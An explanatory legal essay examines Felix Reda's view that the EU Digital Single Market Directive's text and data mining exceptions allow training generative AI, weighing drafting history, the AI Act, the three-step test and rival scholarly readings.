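# Felix Reda's view that EU text and data mining exceptions permit generative AI training

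## The EU mining exceptions and what Felix Reda says they allow

Felix Reda, a German copyright specialist and former Member of the European Parliament, argues that EU law already lets companies train AI models on copyrighted works without a licence. Rightsholders can prevent this by opting out, and for works on the open web the opt-out must be machine-readable. Reda bases his argument on the *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Digital Single Market (DSM) Directive, which created two copyright exceptions for "text and data mining" (TDM).

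Copyright does not stop anyone from reading. Reda (2021) gives the example of a customer who starts reading a book in a shop, which nobody would call infringement. But a computer has to copy a text before it can process it, and the law reserves copying (legally, "reproduction") to the rightsholder. According to a statement on AI training from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, the machine must hold the works in its working memory during training, at least briefly, and most developers also store them for longer outside the model, where they select and alter them.

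An EU exception from 2001 covers transient copies that form part of a technical process. It does not cover stored collections of works, and university researchers faced this limit before AI companies did. Reda recounts that academic publishers used contracts and technical barriers to stop scholars from building such collections and analysing them by machine, even when their universities had paid for access. Research associations campaigned for an explicit permission, and the 2019 directive granted it.

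In *The New Copyright Directive* (Wolters Kluwer), the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz mentions academics who would limit the reproduction right to uses that exploit a work as a work, so that mining would need no permission. The EU legislature chose an express exception instead, for legal certainty. Margoni and Kretschmer (2022) regret that choice in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*. They think nobody should need an exception to extract information from a work, and they complain that AI development in Europe now depends on having either an exception or a licence. Reda's argument matters because, if training falls outside the exceptions, a developer working in the EU needs permission for every copy that is more than transient.

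### What the two exceptions permit

Article 2(2) of the directive defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, which "includes but is not limited to patterns, trends and correlations". Neither the definition nor the two exceptions mention artificial intelligence or training, so Reda's case has to rest on their general wording, which is wide. Margoni and Kretschmer, who dislike the provision, read it as covering most of what developers do with machine learning.

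The research exception is in Article 3 and the general exception in Article 4. A directive requires member states to change their own laws, and Germany did so in Sections 60d and 44b of its Copyright Act.

| | Research exception (Article 3) | General exception (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
| For what | TDM for scientific research | TDM for any purpose |
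| Access to the works | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Keeping the copies | Allowed for scientific research, including checking results, under appropriate security | Allowed for as long as the mining requires |
| Opt-out by the rightsholder | No | Yes |
| Contract terms against mining | Unenforceable | Enforceable in principle |
| German provision | Section 60d | Section 44b |

The row on contracts comes from Article 7(1), which makes contract terms unenforceable if they contradict the research exception, but does not cover Article 4. In *Articles 3-4*, a guide for the library and open-access groups LIBER and Communia, White and Bogataj Jančič treat this as one of the main differences between the two exceptions, because a contract cannot stop researchers from keeping their copies. A company has no such protection, so a publisher can sell it a subscription under a contract that forbids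 mining.

Companies cannot easily use the stronger exception either. A university may mine with a private partner, but an institute does not count as a research organisation under the directive if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?* explains that Germany's Section 60d permits copying for non-commercial research without the rightsholder's consent. Commercial training of generative models therefore depends on Article 4 and Section 44b.

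Article 4 allows commercial mining only if the developer has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not opted out. Reda mentioned only the opt-out when he described commercial mining in 2021. Under the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs printed before the articles, lawful access includes material freely available online, so an ordinary open web page qualifies. A novel from a pirate site presumably does not, even if its author never opted out.

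The developer may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, which seems to rule out keeping a training corpus as a general-purpose library. The article sets no fixed period, so a company that retrains its models every few months could argue that it always needs the copies. Article 7(2) adds the three-step test, which limits copyright exceptions in general. Under this test, exceptions may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder's legitimate interests.

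The rightsholder must opt out expressly and "in an appropriate manner". For works on the open web, the recitals allow only machine-readable means, such as metadata or a website's terms and conditions. Lawyers still dispute which forms qualify.

Both exceptions lift the right of reproduction and the matching right against extraction from databases, but not the separate right of making available, which covers giving the public access to a work, for instance by posting it online. This limit is important to Reda's later argument. The drafters could have lifted both the reproduction and making-available rights, as they did for digital teaching in Article 5 of the same directive, but Articles 3 and 4 name only the reproduction right. A developer may therefore hold a copy that it has no right to show to anyone else.

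These rules may change, as the directive is under review. In July 2026, EARE (2026), an alliance that lobbies for research, responded to the review's call for evidence and asked that any new copyright initiative be preceded by an assessment of its effects on the mining exceptions.

### Reda's part in the law and his later work

Felix Reda was a member of the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party from 1 July 2014 to 1 July 2019 and a vice-chair of the Greens/EFA group, according to the Parliament's *Felix REDA* page. He sat throughout on the Legal Affairs Committee, which handles copyright. In 2015 he drafted a parliamentary report on copyright reform that asked for a mandatory right to mine scientific publications across the EU. Research Professional News reported that the committee kept a recommendation on mining but removed the mandatory part.

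The European Commission proposed the DSM Directive in September 2016. Parliament's lead negotiator was Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat. On his page about the negotiations, Reda describes himself as shadow rapporteur for the Greens/EFA group. A shadow rapporteur follows a file for one political group and negotiates compromise texts with the lead negotiator.

The Commission's draft allowed only research institutions to mine text and data, and only for scientific research. Reda, in *Article 3 of the proposed EU copyright reform/expansion*, objected that this would shut out companies, journalists, independent researchers and hobbyists. He listed "training artificial intelligence systems" among the uses of mining, and warned that European AI companies would lose ground to foreign competitors. The Next Web (2017) reports that he helped organise an event that year at which European start-ups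 described how the reform would affect them. The final negotiations produced a mandatory exception open to everyone, according to Communia's *Text and Data Mining*.

He nevertheless voted against the directive. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2019) lists him among the nine members of the Legal Affairs Committee who opposed the negotiated text on 26 February 2019, against sixteen in favour. In the full Parliament on 26 March, he voted to open the text to amendments and, when that failed, voted against the whole text, according to SaveYourInternet's *Germany*, a campaign's record of the votes. He objected mostly to other articles. In Greens/EFA's press release *Copyright Directive* (2019), he attacked the law for restricting freedom online, and the release singled out the new right for press publishers and the pressure on platforms to filter uploads.

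Reda defends AI training under Article 4 of a directive that he tried to stop. His votes are weak evidence of how he read that article, because members had to accept or reject the directive as a whole. He took part in the negotiations, so he knows how the text came about. He is also a party to the dispute, because he was pressing for a broad exception, with AI among his reasons, before Article 4 existed in its final form.

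After leaving Parliament, he joined the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (Society for Civil Rights), a German organisation that brings strategic lawsuits. He led its control © project, which Communia's *Felix Reda* describes as defending fundamental rights against copyright overreach. He moved to GitHub in March 2024. GitHub's *Felix Reda* page lists him as Director of Developer Policy, but he had become Senior Director by early 2026, according to FOSDEM's *Felix Reda* (2026), a speaker biography for an open source conference in Brussels. He also sits on the board of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte.

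GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which trains and sells AI. GitHub also trains its own AI models, and it announced that from 24 April 2026 it would use data from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, to improve them unless those users opted out. Reda's employer therefore gains if his reading of the directive is right. The timing counts somewhat in his favour, however, because he had wanted companies to be able to mine text and data since the negotiations, and he published his best-known defence of AI training nearly three years before he took the job. When that article appeared, AI News (2021) introduced him as a researcher and former MEP.

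### From Copilot to open source AI

The July 2021 article was about Copilot, which GitHub had just released as a test version. Copilot suggests code to programmers as they type, and its training material included the public code that GitHub hosts. Much of that code carries a copyleft licence such as the GPL, which lets anyone copy, change and share a program as long as they share any derivative under the same terms. GitHub planned to charge for Copilot and had not put it under a copyleft licence. Some programmers accused the company of infringing their copyright.

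Reda replied that scraping copyrighted work in the EU "is legal, regardless of the licence used". A licence gives permission, with conditions attached, for acts that would otherwise infringe. If the statute already permits the act, the developer does not need the licence and is not bound by its conditions. The same applies to GPL code, a newspaper article or a photograph with no licence. Article 4 clearly applies to code because it expressly covers the special rights in computer programs. Article 3 does not name those rights, and Margoni and Kretschmer could find no clear reason in the directive's preamble for the difference.

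The claim that mining is allowed "regardless of the licence" is a little too broad, for two reasons. First, as Reda himself noted, rightsholders can opt out of commercial mining by machine-readable means, such as robots.txt, a small file that tells automated visitors which pages of a website to leave alone. Second, under Article 7(1), contracts can override the general exception, so a licence that expressly reserved mining rights in a suitable form could well matter. The GPL contains no such reservation, so Reda's conclusion about GPL code still holds.

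Much of the article appealed to copyleft supporters' own interests. Copyleft uses copyright to keep software free, and Reda thought it absurd for its supporters to demand wider copyright, which record labels and publishers would exploit far more effectively than they could. He also argued that Copilot's output was not a derivative work of the code it had learned from, which is a separate question from whether GitHub could copy the code for training. Although he was defending a Microsoft product, he opposed any copyright for machine-made works and named Microsoft among the companies that would profit most from it.

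By 2024 he was applying the same reading of the law to another dispute, over how to define open source AI. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, was drafting the definition. Some participants wanted it to require developers to publish their training data, much as open source software requires published source code. Reda argued against them in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*, basing his argument on the difference between copying a work and making it available.

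Reda's example is a text that anyone can read on the web. The rightsholder has reserved all rights under copyright but has not opted out of mining. (Reda evidently does not regard the phrase "all rights reserved" as an opt-out in itself.) A developer who downloads the text to train a model is reproducing a lawfully accessible work with no reservation against mining, which Article 4 permits. If the developer then posts the training dataset, including the text, for others to download, the developer is making the work available, which Article 4 does not cover. The reserved rights then apply in full, so publishing the text is unlawful.

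Reda proposes that developers publish information about the data instead of the data itself. A developer would state which version of the text it used, when, how and from which site it fetched the text, and how it split the text into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. A second developer could then rely on the same exception to fetch the text independently and build an equivalent system, without either developer publishing anyone else's work. The draft definition accepted such a description if it was good enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system.

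In Reda's view, a duty to publish the data would force open source developers to give up the mining exceptions, while companies that keep their models and data secret could go on using them. He found that perverse in a law meant to encourage innovation. He did not think public domain material could fill the gap, because the public domain differs from country to country. Works by US government employees are free of copyright in the United States but protected elsewhere, and the earliest Mickey Mouse is out of copyright in the United States but still protected in Germany because of an 1892 treaty. These differences matter when developers post works online, because they must then comply with the law of every country where people can open the page, rather than only the law of the place where the copying happens.

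The directive's wording supports the distinction between the two rights. It gives less support to Reda's statement that the EU exceptions "explicitly" allow mining for AI training, because the articles never mention training. He defended the point more fully on the Infojustice site in September 2024, in reply to a study that concluded AI training falls outside the exception. His 2026 conference talks were on age verification and public funding for open source software, so the case for his reading still rests on his writing from 2021 and 2024.

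His proposal is weaker in practice than in law. His example assumes that a text's old versions stay online and that its owner never opts out. But many websites disappear or change without keeping a record. An owner may also opt out after the first developer has copied the text, and a later company could then no longer rely on Article 4 to follow the published description.

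## What the statutes and their history show

Reda's September 2024 statement on Infojustice was a reply to a study that Tim Dornis and Sebastian Stober wrote for the German authors' group Initiative Urheberrecht. Part of his answer concerns how models work. The part about legislation comes down to four claims:

- Lawmakers expressly wanted to support AI innovation when they introduced the general exception.
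- A law that favours innovation should cover developments that have not happened yet.
- Generative AI existed during the negotiations, and people discussed it then, mainly as automated text generation and voice assistants.
- The AI Act has since clarified that the general exception and its opt-out apply to training.

Reda does not need all four, because if a law of this kind covers techniques that nobody foresaw, what the negotiators knew about text generators in 2018 hardly matters.

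### Support for AI as an aim

The directive is vaguer than Reda suggests. Recital 8 of Directive (EU) 2019/790 describes mining as the automated computational analysis of digital information, which can yield new knowledge and reveal new trends. It presents mining as common across the digital economy and especially useful to researchers. Another recital states that lawmakers should reassess the existing exceptions for research and innovation in light of new uses. The recital introducing the general exception lists the development of new applications or technologies among the purposes of mining, but none of these recitals mentions artificial intelligence.

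Petra Žikovská, a copyright scholar at Charles University in Prague, reviews the drafting history in *Assessment of the Applicability of the TDM Exception* (2025). She rejects Reda's reading, but several of the documents she quotes support it. In February 2018 the copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati told the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee in a briefing that classical mining and machine learning use the same key algorithms to find patterns. That September the Dutch member Marietje Schaake told the full Parliament that clear mining exceptions were "crucial for the development of Europe's artificial intelligence industry". In June 2019 Parliament's research service explained that the negotiators had added Article 4 to help develop data analytics and AI.

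The research service wrote that explanation after the vote, and its staff are not lawmakers. But they wrote it more than three years before ChatGPT, when nobody had a reason to distort the history of Article 4 to cover chatbots. Reda's claim is sound for AI in general, though it doesn't establish which kinds of AI the lawmakers had in mind.

### What the drafters knew about generative systems

Margoni and Kretschmer call Article 4 a last-minute addition, which is true of its final form, but the idea was older. In December 2016 members of the Dutch party VVD asked the Commission why its proposal left out companies' research departments. Amendments from 2017 would have opened mining to start-ups, journalists or anyone with lawful access. In September 2018 Parliament adopted an exception that each member state could choose whether to introduce. It was open to companies and included a machine-readable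 opt-out. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, also wanted an optional exception, but the negotiators made it mandatory in February 2019.

Few outsiders noticed, because the public argument was about platforms and press publishers. Because the article was added late, there is also little official explanation of what its drafters expected it to do.

Žikovská tried to fill that gap with the subjective historical method, which treats a law's text as a result of the lawmakers' will and looks for that will in what they wrote and said. She read the committee and working-group minutes, official visit reports, expert briefings and amendments on Parliament's website in date order, and also used recordings of plenary debates. She concluded that members of Parliament should have had a general grasp of AI, and that the link between mining and AI was known before the directive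 passed. But in her account they thought of AI as a tool for analysing data. Generative systems had not yet reached the public, so she could not infer that lawmakers wanted Article 4 to cover training them.

In 2017, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee produced a report on robotics that asked for criteria for copyright in works produced by computers or robots. One member had proposed denying such works copyright altogether. The members debating this must have had some idea that machines could produce such works. In September 2018, committee members visited start-ups in Montpellier and discussed access to data for AI training. Bernt Hugenholtz's early commentary for Wolters Kluwer gave the Next Rembrandt, a computer-made portrait in Rembrandt's style, as an example of text and data mining in the arts.

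None of these documents shows negotiators discussing generative AI as a reason for Article 4. Reda was there and says the discussions took place, but he cites no record of them, so his claim is plausible but unproven. Žikovská worked from published papers and reports no interviews, so she could easily have missed private discussions. She also warns that participants' memories fade.

Žikovská found no intention among the lawmakers to include generative training, which is different from finding that they intended to exclude it. She blurs the two in her abstract, where she concludes that such training "was not their will". Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI and the EU Copyright Law's Blind Spots* cites her study more carefully, as confirmation that the lawmakers did not have generative AI in mind. Žikovská also accepts that a law's wording should prevail when it conflicts with its makers'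 will, because most people cannot discover that will.

The definition in Article 2(2) of Directive (EU) 2019/790 covers "any" automated analytical technique and does not limit the information it may generate to patterns, trends and correlations. A technique invented after 2019 can therefore qualify, which supports Reda on this point. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar, objects in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The TDM Opt-Out in the EU* (2025) that lawmakers could not make an informed choice about a technology they did not know. This is a good reason to review Article 4, but lawmakers' ignorance of a technology does not exclude it from a definition written in general terms.

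Reda's principle also has a limit. A law can cover every future form of analysis without covering anything else. Whether training is analysis depends on the statutory definition and on what happens inside the model, not on how much enthusiasm there was for innovation in 2019.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act is Reda's best legislative evidence. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the DSM Directive.

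The reasoning is in recital 105, which the European Commission reproduces online. It says that developers of large generative models need vast amounts of text, images and other data, and may use mining techniques extensively "in this context for the retrieval and analysis of such content". Any use of protected content requires permission unless an exception applies. The recital then describes the directive's mining rules and ends by stating that providers need permission to mine works whose owners have opted out. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2024) concludes from this that anyone mining protected works needs either permission or an exception such as Article 3 or 4.

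The recital seems to imply that a provider may mine a work without permission if nobody has opted out. But the recital is about mining, which it places in the context of training without equating the two. It is therefore consistent with the view that mining ends once the dataset is ready and that training is a further act.

On that reading, the duty in Article 53 would have very little effect. If training always required a licence, a provider would need permission for every protected work, whether or not its owner had opted out. By checking for opt-outs, the provider would learn only which works it could collect, and it would still need a licence to train on them. It is hard to see why lawmakers would then have singled out opt-outs. The duty makes much more sense if the general exception covers at least some of the copying involved in training.

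The best answer to this comes from Nicola Lucchi, a law professor at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Lucchi 2025) grants that the Act presupposes that training is lawful under the mining exception, but denies that the Act affirms it. On this view, Article 53 is procedural. It sets out what providers must do if they rely on the exception, and a provider who relies on the exception wrongly gains nothing from the article. Recital 108, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, supports this view, since it says the Act "does not affect the enforcement of copyright rules".

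This refutes the view that the AI Act created a right to train, but Reda claims only that the Act reflects the legislature's interpretation of an exception that already existed. What the Act presupposes is some evidence of that interpretation.

Reda refers to "the European legislator" as if the same people had passed both the directive and the AI Act, but the Parliament that passed the Act was elected in May 2019, after the vote on the directive. The Act is therefore not firsthand evidence of what the earlier Parliament intended. The later Parliament could have amended Article 4 to mention training but did not.

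Still, judges try to read related laws consistently, so they could prefer a reading of Article 4 that gives Article 53 a purpose. Recitals don't bind them, but as the Law Society of Ireland's *Clash of the titans* points out, EU courts often use recitals to interpret ambiguous provisions. So although the AI Act is poor evidence of what Article 4's drafters wanted, it is decent evidence of what the article means now.

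The European Alliance for Research Excellence (2025), a research lobby that supports Reda's reading, advised Parliament against reopening a debate it considered resolved. The European Commission was more cautious in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), where it restated the recital's rule on opt-outs and said that the Court of Justice would rule on the interpretation of Article 4 in Case C-250/25.

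### The case for a narrow exception

Lucchi's July 2025 study, written at the request of Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, contains the fullest version of the rival reading. It starts from the words "analytical technique". Software that scans a thousand medical articles for links between drugs and side effects extracts knowledge from them. A generative model trained on the same articles can write text that imitates them, which requires it to learn from their expression as well as their findings. Copyright protects the expression but not the facts. Article 4 permits copying only for mining, so in Lucchi's view it does not cover copying for synthesis, even if the developer had lawful access and nobody opted out.

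The Court of Justice also interprets copyright exceptions strictly, which counts against extending one to a doubtful case. A broad reading would make Article 4 close to a compulsory licence, which Lucchi says the legislature deliberately avoided. The directive's aim of promoting innovation doesn't rebut these arguments, because the legislature also wanted a working market for protected works.

Most of Reda's history doesn't refute this version of the argument, since lawmakers may well have wanted to help AI but meant only the kind that analyses. The main question is whether information has to be the final product of the mining. A developer could reply that training does generate information, namely the statistical patterns stored in the model, and that producing text is a later act with its own rules. Lucchi would treat the analysis and the imitation as one process with one purpose. The definition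 doesn't clearly support either reading.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. When making the point about analysis, Lucchi omits the words "includes but is not limited to" from the quoted definition. A compulsory licence leaves the rightsholder no way to refuse, whereas Article 4 allows an opt-out. Lucchi replies that opt-outs work badly for small creators and may breach the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which forbids making protection depend on formalities. Lucchi also cites the Commission's 2016 impact assessment as evidence of Article 4's purpose. The assessment gave examples such as medical research and never mentioned machine learning, but it accompanied a proposal that contained no general exception.

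Lucchi is also less certain in the study than in its summary. Lucchi states as "a clear conclusion" that generative training falls outside both exceptions, but elsewhere warns that excluding all commercial training "may overstate a legal position that remains unsettled". Lucchi reports a Council survey from December 2024 in which most member states found the existing framework generally sufficient, though a majority wanted more clarity and some thought certain training uses might fall outside the exception.

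Much of the study concerns what the law should be. Lucchi proposes moving Article 4 towards prior permission and creating a statutory payment for authors. Someone can support both proposals and still think Reda reads the present law correctly. The first proposal fits his reading rather well, since the change would be less necessary if Article 4 already excluded training.

Axel Voss, Parliament's lead negotiator on the directive, has said that lawmakers intended a narrow exception. Like Reda, he knows the negotiations first-hand but is recalling them years later in the middle of a political fight. According to Lucchi, the report from Voss's committee proposed an exception for anyone with lawful access unless the rightsholder had opted out, but left it optional for member states. That option made the proposal narrower than the final law, although it did not limit mining to researchers. By June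 2025 Voss was calling the AI Act's reference to the directive "inadequate", a criticism that seems to assume lawmakers had chosen the rule he was objecting to.

Voss then steered a resolution on the subject through Parliament, which adopted it by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Parliament's record of the vote. Table.Media's *AI and copyright* (2026) describes the text as an own-initiative report, which means that it stated Parliament's opinion and asked the Commission to act but did not change the law.

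The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) is worded more mildly than the politics around it. Parliament "notes the ambiguities thus far in the application of" the DSM Directive to generative training and recommends swift clarification of the legal conditions for such training. It calls the present law "insufficient to address the challenge of licensing copyrighted material" for generative AI and asks for an additional legal framework. It also wants the Commission to assess the existing rules "without presupposing the need for legislative revision".

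The resolution never says that Article 4 excludes training. It lists ignoring opt-outs among the ways AI providers break copyright rules, which makes sense only if opt-outs have legal effect. EARE had asked Parliament to delete a passage that treated the lawfulness of training as a key legal question, but Parliament kept the question in the text. The vote therefore counts against the claim that the AI Act settled everything, but it gives little support to Lucchi's claim that training is outside the exception.

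The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, takes a position between the two. It thinks the exceptions can cover "some operations of training" but certainly not every stage in the life of an AI system, from curating a dataset to generating an image. Reda could accept much of this, because he has never argued that Article 4 lets anyone publish protected works. But his position requires the exception to cover all the copying needed to train a model. If it covered collecting the data but not the training itself, developers would still need licences.

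### The three-step test

Even if training counts as mining, it must also pass the three-step test, which the directive applies to its exceptions. Lucchi argues that generative training fails every part of that test. Training on this scale is routine industrial practice and no longer a special case. Models produce substitutes for the works they learned from, which conflicts with normal exploitation, including the market for licences. Authors suffer unreasonable harm because developers use their work without payment and often without telling them.

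The first of these objections is rather weak. Article 4 is open to everyone for any purpose, so it was bound to be used heavily. If heavy use disqualified the exception, it could have worked only while few people relied on it.

The objection about substitutes is more serious. In *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, Senftleben calls it the market dilution argument. It holds that machine output may flood the market for human work even when it copies no particular work. He replies that the test protects the normal exploitation of "the work", meaning a specific work. Copyright doesn't protect styles or ideas, so competition from something in the same style doesn't take away anything copyright gave the author. If a model reproduces protected expression, the rightsholder can sue over that output without relying on the test.

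Senftleben also objects to the consequences of finding that generative training always conflicts with normal exploitation. The delegates at the 1967 conference that first adopted the test recognised that an exception which causes such a conflict is not allowed at all. Lawmakers therefore could not permit training even in return for a statutory payment to authors. Only individual licences would remain, and those tend to favour large rightsholders. This policy argument would not be enough to uphold Article 4 if his legal argument failed. But his legal argument is good, and Lucchi's theory of substitution does not clearly address the point about style.

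Unreasonable harm is the most serious of the objections to Reda's view based on the test, and Senftleben concedes some of it. He thinks that an exception allowing training without any payment may unreasonably prejudice authors, and that fair remuneration could reduce the harm to a permissible level. Article 4 does not provide for payment. Reda's side can reply that rightsholders can opt out and then negotiate. How far that helps depends on whether opt-outs work, and they may not work for an individual illustrator whose pictures are on hundreds of websites.

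### Italy's law and the Commission's review

Italy's Law 132/2025 added Article 70-septies to the country's copyright act. The article permits copying from lawfully accessible works for text and data mining through AI models and systems, including generative ones, in line with Italy's versions of the research and general exceptions. Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer organisation, discusses the article in its evidence to the Commission.

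The Italian provision is close to what Reda has argued since 2021, and it shows that a national parliament saw no contradiction between generative AI and the mining rules. But the article refers to mining *through* AI systems, which could mean using a finished model to analyse texts, and it only refers back to the existing exceptions. Italy also cannot decide what an EU directive means for other member states. If the Court of Justice reads Article 4 narrowly, the Italian provision will have to follow that reading.

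The Commission could propose a change to the directive. In June 2026 it was gathering evidence for a copyright impact assessment, and it has told Parliament that its review will examine the mining exceptions' impact and whether they are still relevant. It is also exploring changes to copyright law to help creators, new measures to support licensing, and a registry for rightsholders' opt-outs. A registry would strengthen the system Reda defends, but a general licensing requirement would replace it.

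## What the way models are trained shows

A developer training a model may copy the same novel several times, and each copy needs its own legal basis. Article 4 permits copying for text and data mining, so it can cover some of these copies but not others.

### Where the copying happens

Copying begins when the developer collects the data. Dornis and Stober explain in *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle* (2024) that a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, usually holds each page in working memory only briefly. It picks out links and useful material and stores the material permanently. The stored copies fall under Article 4 if the developer's later use of them counts as mining. Some datasets contain no works. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of links to images with short descriptions, so anyone who trains on it must download the images, which makes new copies.

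The developer then filters out duplicates and unwanted material and converts the rest into a form the model can process, such as tokens for text. Anyone with the converted version can usually restore the original almost without loss, so a tokenised novel is still a copy of the novel. Making these copies fits the definition of mining about as well as making the earlier ones does, because a computer has to be able to process a text to look for patterns in it.

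Some German lawyers object that the exceptions permit copying but not alteration. The law professor Malte Stieper replies in *Die Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Training generativer KI* (2025) that the exceptions permit any changes the analysis requires. His article is mainly about the research exception, but both exceptions use the same definition of mining. The article grew out of a legal opinion for the German Library Association, which has an interest in broad exceptions.

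Most of the technical dispute is about the training itself. The software gives a language model a passage and has it assign a probability to each possible next token. It then compares the result with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this across the dataset, often making further temporary copies. The parameters come to hold information about which tokens tend to follow which, and this looks a lot like the "patterns" and "correlations" in the directive. Text+, a German consortium for language research data, maintains in *Why the training of Large Language Models falls within the scope of...* that training matches the directive's definition perfectly.

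The finished model may contain a further copy if it has retained a passage closely enough to output it. Stieper accepts all the earlier copying as mining but thinks the exceptions don't cover this copy, because it results from the mining and doesn't help make it possible. The definition of mining fits the output stage worst, because a model that writes a story for a user is not analysing the works it learned from.

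### Dornis and Stober's case against generative training

Initiative Urheberrecht, which commissioned the 2024 study, represents about 140,000 authors and performers through 45 member organisations. Stober, a professor of artificial intelligence in Magdeburg, wrote the technical part, and Dornis, a professor of civil law and intellectual property in Hanover, wrote the legal part. Reda described the pair as "not known for legal analysis of copyright", which is an odd remark about a professor of intellectual property and doesn't answer their argument. In *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025), they acknowledge that the prevailing view in Europe is that the mining exception applies.

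Stober also conceded in an interview, heise online's *Copyright and AI training*, that the mining rules allow developers to collect data for training AI models. He and Dornis object to the generative training itself. To them, as to Lucchi, mining means gaining knowledge from data. A researcher might mine thousands of court judgments for the date, the judges, the parties and the outcome, and discover hidden tendencies in how courts decide. The judges' prose is irrelevant to that project, but a generative model would have to learn it. Dornis and Stober add that nobody gains insight directly from the training, since developers can't simply read a model's parameters to see what it has learned.

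An example in Stober's own chapter makes this position harder to defend. Researchers trained a generative model on videos of laboratory animals and used what it had learned to identify patterns of behaviour. Dornis and Stober count this as mining because the researchers did not want the model to generate more videos. On their view, then, whether the same kind of training counts as mining depends on the developer's purpose, but Article 4 lets people mine for any purpose.

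They would need the definition to exclude training whose results stay inside the model. Stieper finds no such limit. The directive's German text requires only a technique that helps someone obtain information, and Stieper thinks this can include what people learn from the trained model's output. That reading seems strained for a chatbot that writes poems. But the reply to Lucchi also applies here, since the patterns stored in the model are information even if nobody can read them.

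### Syntax and wording

Dornis and Stober's central claim, in their English summary *Copyright law & training of generative AI* (2024), is that text and data mining uses only semantic information, meaning the content of a text, while generative training also extracts syntactic information, "including the elements of copyright-protected expression".

A story might contain the sentence "The last ferry left at nine, dragging its lights behind it like a torn hem." A program that reconstructs old timetables would keep only the fact that the ferry left at nine. A language model, however, is trained to predict "hem" after "like a torn", which adjusts its parameters slightly to make the author's wording more likely.

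In his reply to Infojustice, Reda called the argument indefensible because syntactic information "is not protected by copyright to begin with". He is right if syntax means grammar. The ferry sentence has a main clause followed by a participle phrase, and anyone may write another sentence built the same way. But the comparison of the lights to a torn hem is the author's own, and copyright may well protect it. Dornis and Stober also use "syntax" to cover such comparisons, so Reda answered a weaker claim than the one they made.

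The problem comes partly from their choice of word. Copyright can protect a plot or a character, which belong to a text's meaning, and it doesn't protect a stock phrase, so its limits don't follow the line between syntax and meaning. Mining has also long included the study of syntax. Stieper's example is scholars who analyse sentence patterns to work out who wrote an anonymous text. Nothing in the definition's wording excludes them, and it would be strange if it did.

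A better reply than Reda's is that anyone who mines a protected work has to copy its wording along with its facts. A developer who copies the ferry story to learn how English similes work has copied the author's expression, but the exception permits that kind of copy. Whether the model retains the wording after training matters more. A model that retains only a faint tendency to put "hem" after "torn" has not kept the author's sentence, but the reply fails if the model can output the whole story.

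### How much models memorise

Stober's chapter suggests that current generative models have no separate store for the works they train on, and that memorising a passage takes up capacity the model could use for general patterns. A model trained on a large dataset can memorise small fractions of it at best. It is most likely to memorise passages that occur often, such as common quotations or Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice".

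Dornis and Stober summarise an experiment by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in which larger language models memorised two to five times as much as smaller ones in the same family. Passages repeated in the training data were also easier to recover. Image models memorise too. In another experiment Dornis and Stober describe, prompts containing the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" led an image model to reproduce a particular sofa from its training data about 20% of the time.

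In the legal argument, Dornis treats the training data in general as represented inside the model and therefore copied there. The evidence in the technical chapter supports that conclusion only for the works, or parts of works, that a model has memorised.

Some of Reda's allies make the opposite mistake. Text+ says that models rarely reproduce training data, and that they do so through coincidence or hostile prompting. Bonadio (2026) argues in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that training encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression, but adds that more empirical evidence would be valuable.

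There is now quite a lot of such evidence. In January 2026 Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues showed in *Extracting books from production language models* that they could recover long parts of copyrighted books from four production models, which companies offer to the public. They counted only long, continuous stretches of nearly verbatim text, which are unlikely to be coincidence. They did this even though developers build in safeguards, partly to prevent verbatim output of copyrighted text. They also cite a 2025 study of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It found far more memorisation of copyrighted books than researchers had previously recognised. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books so thoroughly that researchers could easily extract long passages.

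These researchers were deliberately trying to recover books, so their results reveal little about how often an ordinary user receives a protected passage. The results also don't show that models memorise most books, and the four production models are older than those on sale at the end of 2026. But nobody recovers page after page of a novel by coincidence, so the text must be in the parameters in some form, even if no engineer could locate it.

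Whether that form is legally a copy is a separate question, which is central to *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Stieper thinks a model is not a copy if even an expert can't find the work in it and the text reappears only unpredictably. A reader's comment on Reda's 2021 article supports the opposite view by comparing a model to a compressed video, which is also a new encoding that has lost some detail, yet copyright still protects the film. The comparison fits a heavily memorised novel fairly well, but not a web page that has only slightly affected the model's word probabilities.

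### Whether offering a model makes works available

Dornis and Stober also argue that a company makes the works inside a model available to the public when it offers the model through a website or as a download. If they are right, the mining exceptions would be no defence for offering the model, and German courts could apply German law to a model trained in another country if people in Germany can use it. Reda suspected that they had "shoehorned in" the claim for this purpose. The claim could still be correct even if he is right about their motive.

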